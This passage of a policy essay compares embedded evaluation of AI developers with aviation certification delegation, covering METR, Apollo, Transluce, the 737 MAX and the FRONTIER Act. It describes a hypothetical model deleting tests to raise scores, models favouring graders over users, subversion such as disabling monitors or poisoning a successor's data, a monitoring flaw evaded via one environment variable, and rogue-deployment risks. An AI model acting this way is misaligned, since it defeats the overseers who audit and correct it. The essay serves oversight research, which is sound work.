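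| Monitoring records | Activity that no monitor covers; alerts nobody read | Choose a session from the computing bill and look for it in the monitoring log |
| Incident log | Repeated causes; repairs nobody tested | Choose a closed incident and try to make it happen again |

Suppose the auditor picks a task in which Tern has to speed up a slow program, and finds that several of the highest-scoring attempts deleted the slowest test. The auditor can check whether later checkpoints delete tests more often, whether the monitors flagged the deletions, and what the staff did about them. If the staff repaired the task but kept training from the affected checkpoint, Tern may still delete tests.

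Comparing checkpoints is worthwhile even when the latest one looks acceptable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Testing only the final checkpoint would show how strong this tendency is, but not whether it is growing.

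An auditor who checks monitoring records by sampling the monitoring log can find badly handled alerts, but not sessions that are missing from the log. To find those, the auditor can start from computing bills, which give an independent list of sessions to check. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw at Anthropic that could leave such gaps. Changing a single environment variable, a setting on the machine running an AI agent, caused the system to misclassify the agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it.

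### METR's team at Anthropic

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested checkpoints remotely and did not see the surrounding systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

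Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the evidence on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

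*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions about safety. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. In METR's first major report after the announcement, that right covered any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had required removals and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Those disclosures are a useful safeguard, but a company may still be able to remove most of the support for a conclusion it cannot veto.

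### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a different subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' safeguards | Six people for four months; two public reports |
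| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run; can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some of what it learns |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI; no publication about internal-only models |

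METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitors. METR's main assessment is the closest of the four to a development review, because it examines one training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. Its researchers analyse models' internal workings so that OpenAI's staff can fix problems, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

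Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

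The ban on publishing results about internal-only models weakens the arrangement's public reporting. Much of the case for inside access is that harm can occur before release, but Transluce's public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. The committee will receive the full version. Transluce and OpenAI intend to broaden access in early 2027.

The terms also bar Apollo from publishing anything based on a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a result is unfavourable.

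Aviation reviewers also look for records to support what engineers say, so OpenAI's rule is not unusual in itself. But if an employee mentions that nobody reads the weekend alerts, the auditor has a lead to check, even if the company refuses to confirm it. The terms let Apollo pursue that lead, provided its access covers the records it needs.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. A model might, for example, disable a monitor or plant misleading examples in its successor's training data. The team will assess four claims:

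1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

OpenAI will start by giving Apollo selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and records of changes to training. Apollo will also see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and can talk to researchers who know the background. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection.

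Of these claims, an auditor can probably investigate the one about training best, because it rests on tasks and graders. But a task can reward subversion without anyone noticing. The claim about tests is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose OpenAI's logs contain a million internal sessions and no sign of subversion. That is encouraging if the monitors would have caught most attempts, but close to worthless as evidence if they can detect only models that state their intentions outright. Apollo could measure how well the monitors work by planting realistic examples of subversion in the logs and counting how many are flagged. If the monitors missed half, a clean log would be much weaker evidence than it looked.

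### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say these agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" to internal systems that Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

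OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both descriptions can be true, since a company can open very sensitive systems to outsiders and still restrict those outsiders far more than its staff. But the critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman described. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling an accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots,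 which OpenAI did not have to run.

The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging, because without informal contact an assessor has to know what to ask for. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and requiring the developer to explain each refusal. An authority could adopt that rule and also protect any employee who approaches an auditor.

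### What evaluators have found from inside

The early results are good enough to justify the effort, particularly for monitoring, where outside testers have twice found faults within weeks that the developers had missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, including the misclassified traffic. METR reported similar success in October, when one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitors.

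METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues say that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. An accident investigator who could not examine the aircraft would have a similar difficulty. The investigators also had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

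METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR then asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

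The report sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions a model is able to take), motive (whether it might try to take them) and opportunity (whether it could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that the models plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months, so the finding that models lacked those means should not be applied to models from late 2026.

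METR disclosed several weaknesses in its process. Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could have withdrawn without readers knowing. METR did not always mention redactions it considered unimportant. Because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. The companies could not veto the report itself, which METR describes as an improvement over some earlier agreements.

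In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the narrower question of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research and development. According to NPR, the report on Anthropic's use of AI to significantly speed up model development raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful models autonomously. Faster development also affects the timing of audits, because more progress happens between visits scheduled at fixed intervals.

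Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had shared its highest-level conclusions freely. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is credible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But outsiders cannot check how METR weighed ambiguous evidence they cannot see. The public does not see aviation source code either, but the aviation authority can inspect it. A public authority with its own copy of METR's full assessment could reconsider METR's judgement without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

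On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Its May review of the corresponding section in the February report had found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough (METR, 2026). Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

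### Scheduled reviews and continuous presence

Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and treat periodic visits as a stopgap. The main argument for this is that periodic visits can be too slow. Larkfield could start and finish its six-week run between two quarterly visits, so the auditors could examine it only afterwards. Evaluators who are already on site also understand the systems and have working access when something goes wrong. METR called the traffic flaw at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

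Continuous presence also has a security advantage. Evaluators who work remotely need credentials that someone can steal, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its keys for public models, though it believes they got no sensitive information. When evaluators work on site, the developer can supply their computers and control what leaves the building. The European Central Bank's inspectors similarly work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

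Scheduled reviews give a company time to prepare its evidence. The FAA encouraged this by suggesting a self-assessment. Such preparation does little harm when records have dates and version numbers that nobody can alter undetected. It would do more harm at an AI developer whose staff could clear months of unread alerts the week before a visit. The auditor could reduce the problem by having new log entries copied immediately to storage the developer cannot edit, choosing the samples personally, and sometimes visiting unannounced.

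Evaluators who stay for months face a different problem because they get to know the people they are judging. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

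The criticism of METR's independence is somewhat overstated. METR has publicly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report and disclosed that it found vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But the May report shows that the need for good relations affected METR's choices, and six people sharing an office with a developer for a year will feel more of that pressure than one person visiting for three weeks. Regular rotation would help, as would a waiting period before evaluators can join the company, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. How an authority appoints and pays evaluators also matters.

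An authority could also divide the work. A resident team would follow the run day to day, while auditors who had never worked with the developer would conduct the audits before staff use and after incidents. These auditors would start by sampling the resident team's records, including those of problems it had decided not to report. Using both methods would cost more than using either alone, and qualified people are scarce. Aviation has the same constraint. Under the FAA order, officials are to consider their workload and travel budgets before committing to close involvement in several projects.

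Neither arrangement has much effect if the developer can ignore the results. Gyges's argument is well supported here, because METR can publish its criticism of a risk report but cannot make Anthropic correct it. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be accountable for the response, that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board and eventually to government. A public authority could also set deadlines. Larkfield might have ten working days to correct an ordinary finding or dispute it in writing, and the authority would decide any dispute. If an auditor ordered a pause because Tern could reach the internet, the pause would take effect immediately and last until the authority lifted it.

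## Deciding who makes the compliance findings

At every review, someone has to decide whether the applicant has met each objective. In American aviation, that person usually works for the applicant. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX gave critics of this arrangement a strong case, but the authorities have kept it because they cannot hire enough specialists to make the findings themselves. An AI authority would find hiring at least as hard.

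### Delegates in the United States and approved companies in Europe

The FAA's individual engineering delegates are called designated engineering representatives, and each specializes in a field such as structures or software. The FAA appoints them, limits what they may approve, and can withdraw the appointment. Some work for one manufacturer and approve only its data, while others are consultants whom any applicant can hire. The applicant pays them in both cases. On the rudder limiter, a software representative might conduct the development review and recommend that the FAA accept the results.

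Since 2005, the FAA has also been able to authorise a whole company unit under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company chooses and pays the unit's members, and the FAA mainly supervises the unit rather than each engineer. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. Before Boeing received this authorisation in 2009, the FAA appointed the company's representatives, who dealt directly with FAA engineers. Afterwards, they answered to the Boeing managers who ran the unit.

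EASA's system has a different legal basis. A company that designs airliners needs a design organisation approval, which it gets by showing that it has a sound system for designing aircraft and checking its own work. Its verification engineers must check each compliance document independently of whoever wrote it. The company then declares compliance in its own name. EASA decides which declarations to examine, based on how novel, complex and critical the design is and on the company's record, and can accept the rest without examination. The engineers never act for EASA, so they are not its delegates, although EASA depends on them heavily.

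Both authorities issue the type certificate themselves. The FAA also keeps decisions that amount to making policy, such as granting an exemption or writing special conditions for a new technology. Delegates apply rules the FAA has already settled. In its first years, an AI authority would have few settled rules for delegates to apply, so it would have to make more of the findings itself.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that delegates performed more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. This is the best-known figure for the extent of delegation, but it is a poor guide to engineering because it includes doctors who examine pilots and examiners who test them. For the 737 MAX, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing's unit had eventually become responsible for 79 of the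 aircraft's 91 certification plans, or 87%. These plans cover all parts of an aircraft, not only software. Some plans matter far more than others, so this percentage does not measure the share of the risk that the FAA delegated.

### How MCAS gained authority

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to lift it further, and the controls would have felt lighter to the pilot than the regulations allow. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, without any action by the pilot.

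In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only at high speed, when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air and the aircraft was manoeuvring hard enough to press the crew into their seats. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed MCAS at low speed, where the tail has less effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the requirement for hard manoeuvring, which slow flight does not produce. After that, one faulty airflow-angle sensor could trigger MCAS, and if the pilots corrected the tail, MCAS could move it again a few seconds later.

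Boeing's safety assessment rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Regulations forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic outcome, so Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor if it had rated a false activation catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS alone, without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

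Boeing reviewed the stronger version and left its rating unchanged. According to the inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, nor did the officials who decided what training pilots would need. Those officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing it operated only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

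A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both times, a bad reading from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the crew tried to counter it. ch-aviation's *US FAA allows Boeing to certify B737 MAX, B787 aircraft* (2026) reports that the crashes killed 346 people.

An AI developer could easily repeat this sequence. Suppose Larkfield writes its hazard analysis while Tern can use only a sealed sandbox. In week three, the team gives Tern access to an internal package server because the tasks need it. The engineers who make the change consider it a minor convenience. The people who wrote the hazard analysis never hear of it, and the auditor is still working from the old description.

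### What the investigations said about delegation

The FAA convened a Joint Authorities Technical Review with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In October 2019, the review reported that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Separate groups had received fragments of information about it, so nobody was in a good position to see the combined effect of the changes. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

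The review also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of its delegated unit, and attributed this partly to their conflicting duties. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. The reviewers thought the office had too few experienced engineers, but they did not recommend abolishing delegation.

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee was harsher in its September 2020 report, which described "conflicted representation" among Boeing's delegates. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with a duty to represent the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they had perceived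 undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary had instead judged the certification system sound and delegation an effective part of it. The very low accident rate of American airlines over the preceding decade supports that judgment, but it mostly reflects older designs that airlines had flown for years. It is weak evidence of how well the system handled a new function that changed late.

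FAA employees might also have missed the error. Some of them knew that MCAS had become stronger and did not see the danger. But delegation removed the people most likely to ask about it, and the FAA had kept too little expertise to notice that nobody did.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since then

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the law, the FAA must approve each new member of a company's delegated unit, and members can speak to the agency directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work faces civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and update that information when the system changes. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also gave manufacturers'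 employees the whistleblower protection that airline staff already had.

An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left less room for interference and retaliation. The panel found that some room remained, particularly in decisions about members' pay and who would be laid off first. Three years after a law written specifically to protect the delegates, Boeing could still punish them in ways that an outsider would struggle to detect.

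Boeing has meanwhile regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which news reports sometimes confuse with the power to approve the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual new aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production faults. Under arrangements the FAA (2025) announced in September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternate weeks. The agency found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the task fully to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

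Alternating weeks with Boeing's inspectors let the FAA compare their results directly with its own, which regulators can rarely do. But the inspectors knew when it was their turn and that the FAA would compare the results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in three years. The comparison also involved checking finished aircraft against an approved design, where the right answer is usually clear.

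The FAA had other reasons to watch Boeing's factories. It capped production after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). The cap has since risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

Boeing's authorisation as a whole runs for three years from June 2025, but the FAA now does more of the critical work for design approval. In August 2026 it approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller model, after almost a decade of review. The MCAS errors had involved flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The FAA (2026) says that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on these and other novel or safety-critical areas of the MAX-7.

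### What delegation depends on

A delegate's duty to the authority has to outrank the duty to the employer, and both sides have to know it. Boeing's delegates formally had this duty in 2012. It did not help, because those who kept quiet faced no consequences and had reason to fear speaking up.

The duty therefore needs protection from pressure. The 2024 panel's concern about pay and layoffs shows that a ban on firing delegates is not enough. The authority also needs a say in the delegate's appointment, pay reviews and removal. Anyone the authority appoints should be able to call its staff without asking permission.

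The authority must also be able to check the work, so it needs people who could have done the work themselves. It can check a random sample of the findings. If it repeats 60 of them and agrees with all 60, it can rule out a disagreement rate above about 5% by the 3/n rule. But it can only sample work it knows about, so the developer has to report changes to anything safety-critical as they happen. That rule would have been the most useful one in the case of MCAS, and it is easy to copy.

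### AI assessors are not delegates

None of the groups that now assess AI developers from inside can make a compliance finding in the aviation sense. METR, Apollo Research and Accenture work under agreements with the developers, and no authority has appointed them. A developer that disagrees with their conclusions can proceed anyway, even though those conclusions may be better than those of many officials. The assessors' only obligations to the public come from their contracts and their own consciences.

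AI assessors are at an early stage, even judged as private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the best current assessments lack features standard in established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Such a scale would at least stop a developer from using the same term for a two-week test and a year of full access.

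Proposals for who should do the work in future differ most in who pays and who can end the arrangement.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| A commercial firm | Usually the developer | Either side, within the contract |
| A non-profit | Usually donors, sometimes the developer | Either side, within the agreement |
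| A licensed private verifier | The developer | The developer by changing verifier; the government by revoking the licence |
| A self-regulatory body | Probably the industry | Depends on the law that creates it |
| A government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The legislature |

### Company staff and the OpenAI dismissals

An authority could copy aviation's system most closely by appointing some of a developer's own safety staff as delegates. They know the systems, are already on site, and hear about changes the day they are made. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies, which is a reason both to use it and to worry.

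OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 shows how much protection such people would need. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. The three disputed the company's account and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

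OpenAI's position could be correct. A frontier developer holds information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and sending it through an unapproved channel creates a risk even if the recipient is trustworthy. The researchers' account could also be correct, and a company that wanted to discourage awkward conversations with an evaluator would probably describe the offence in much the same way. The public has not seen what the researchers shared or how they shared it.

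An outsider cannot settle this dispute, which involved contact with an organisation assessing OpenAI. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. A member of Boeing's delegated unit has a legal right to speak to the FAA, so someone other than Boeing would at least hear an argument about how a conversation was conducted.

Existing American law would not clearly have helped. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess severe risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a June 2026 draft in Congress, called the Great American AI Act, would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. The official summary of the bill that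 followed in July has no section on whistleblower protection.

A workable rule would name the people inside a developer who may speak to its assessors, give them a secure channel, and let them use it without seeking approval for each conversation. The developer could still discipline someone who sent model weights to a private email address. But it would have to show the authority its evidence before dismissing anyone on the list, except in an emergency, when it could suspend the person's access on full pay.

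### Accenture, METR and the question of money

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the largest commercial one. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

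Accenture and Anthropic together plan to spend at least $400 million a year. That is more than 25 times the $15 million budget of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and might one day have to check the two companies' work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls CAISI's budget too small to assess models systematically.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. The two formed a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report could hurt a product that Accenture recommends to its own clients. Financial auditing has long had this problem. After Enron collapsed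 in 2001, Congress barred accountants from selling many consulting services to public companies they audit.

Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. It acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet. That is a fair reason to start this way but a less convincing reason to continue, since a few developers could set up a pooled fund themselves without waiting for a law.

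The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, on pollution audits of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who very often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

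The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central fund achieved by itself. Readings of chimney smoke are also much easier to repeat than assessments of Tern's tendency to tamper with tests, where a second team might honestly reach a different answer. Still, the result is a strong argument against letting a developer both select and pay its assessor.

Non-profits avoid some of this. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for its pilot, for example. But a non-profit that needs a developer's goodwill for access can be pressured even if it receives no money, as METR's own account of its May report showed. This pressure varies by organisation. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research says that the group does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be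 disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Redwood can therefore be blunt, but an organisation without a formal relationship usually has less access.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would create two kinds of outside assessor. An auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough.

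A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion. Tern is below the computing threshold, so it would not make Larkfield subject to either duty.

Several parts of the bill address the faults that the 737 MAX exposed. A verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that new information had overturned an earlier conclusion. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff. The verifier's duties would cover models used internally as well as those released. The department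 could order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. This gives it a strong reason to report problems. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

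The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Only a handful of companies could meet the $10 billion threshold, so each would provide a large share of some verifier's income. The bill forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment that depends on the result. For the more important verifiers, it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. Whether a firm like Accenture could qualify would depend on how the department interpreted "independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

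The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A straightforward fix would be for Congress to extend that fee to pay for verification and let the department assign the verifiers, which would come close to the Gujarat arrangement. As drafted, the bill requires the GAO to report every year on how independent the verifiers are, so Congress would at least hear about a problem.

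Supporters see an advantage in leaving the methods to private organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. The risk is that verifiers may have no methods to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, saying its third-party audits relied on methods that do not yet exist. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Verifiers would have to submit their methods to get a licence, so the Commerce Department would need enough expertise to recognise poor methods.

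The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in this area, including outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this provision. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but if the federal verifiers proved weak, no state could require better ones.

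The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026). On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### An industry body or a government agency

A self-regulatory body would put the assessors in one organisation that the industry funds and a public agency oversees. The usual model is FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body can pay well and hire quickly, and no single company controls its income. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists issues that such proposals leave open, including conflicts of interest, funding, and whether the body would have guaranteed access to frontier systems or need each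 developer's permission. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can discipline one without much risk to itself, but an AI body with six members would find it harder to discipline the two largest.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would have federal staff test models and inspect safety practices from the outset. Accredited private verifiers might supplement their work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. This is the simplest way to meet the requirement that assessors owe their duty to the authority, since the assessors are the authority. The difficulty is capacity, because a government department cannot easily match the salaries of AI developers, and an agency with CAISI's present budget would be in a worse position than the FAA office that had 45 people to supervise 1,500.

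### Which findings to hand over

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at nine auditing regimes, including those for airliners, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It scored each industry on factors such as how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard claims were to verify and how sensitive the information was. It compared these scores with how much of the auditing was done by public bodies.

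Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were high and a few companies dominated the market, while private auditors did more where the volume of work was large and the tests were standard, as with radio devices. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internal workings or concern critical risks. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's governance and security and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

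They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors, so assessing five threats at each of four developers at once could take 240 people. They describe these numbers as rough. More importantly, they record who audits whom in each industry but do not measure which regimes work best, so an arrangement may be common for historical reasons rather than because it works well.

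Comparing industries by how involved public bodies are can hide how much those bodies delegate. Stein and colleagues count aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, and the FAA does write the rules, appoint the delegates and issue the certificates. But Boeing's own employees were responsible for most of the plans for the 737 MAX. An AI authority could likewise follow the recommendation fully and still delegate most of its findings.

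Their division also needs one change after the events of 2026. They would leave most security and governance audits to private firms because other industries have established methods for such audits. But the Hugging Face break-in and METR's tests of developers' monitors exposed serious faults in those areas. An authority should make the findings on containment, monitoring and the power to halt a run itself, at least until it has seen several developers get these right. It could sooner give private firms the checks on which two competent people would agree, such as whether Larkfield's staff rescored 500 attempts a week.

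Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation, public bodies first learned from their own access to companies, then wrote standard guidance, and only later passed work to private auditors. An AI authority could make that progression explicit by first making a type of finding itself, then repeating it alongside a delegate for a period, as the FAA did with Boeing on alternate weeks, and handing it over once their findings agreed. The comparison would be more informative if the delegate did not know which findings the authority would repeat.

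## Giving the final approval and handling later changes

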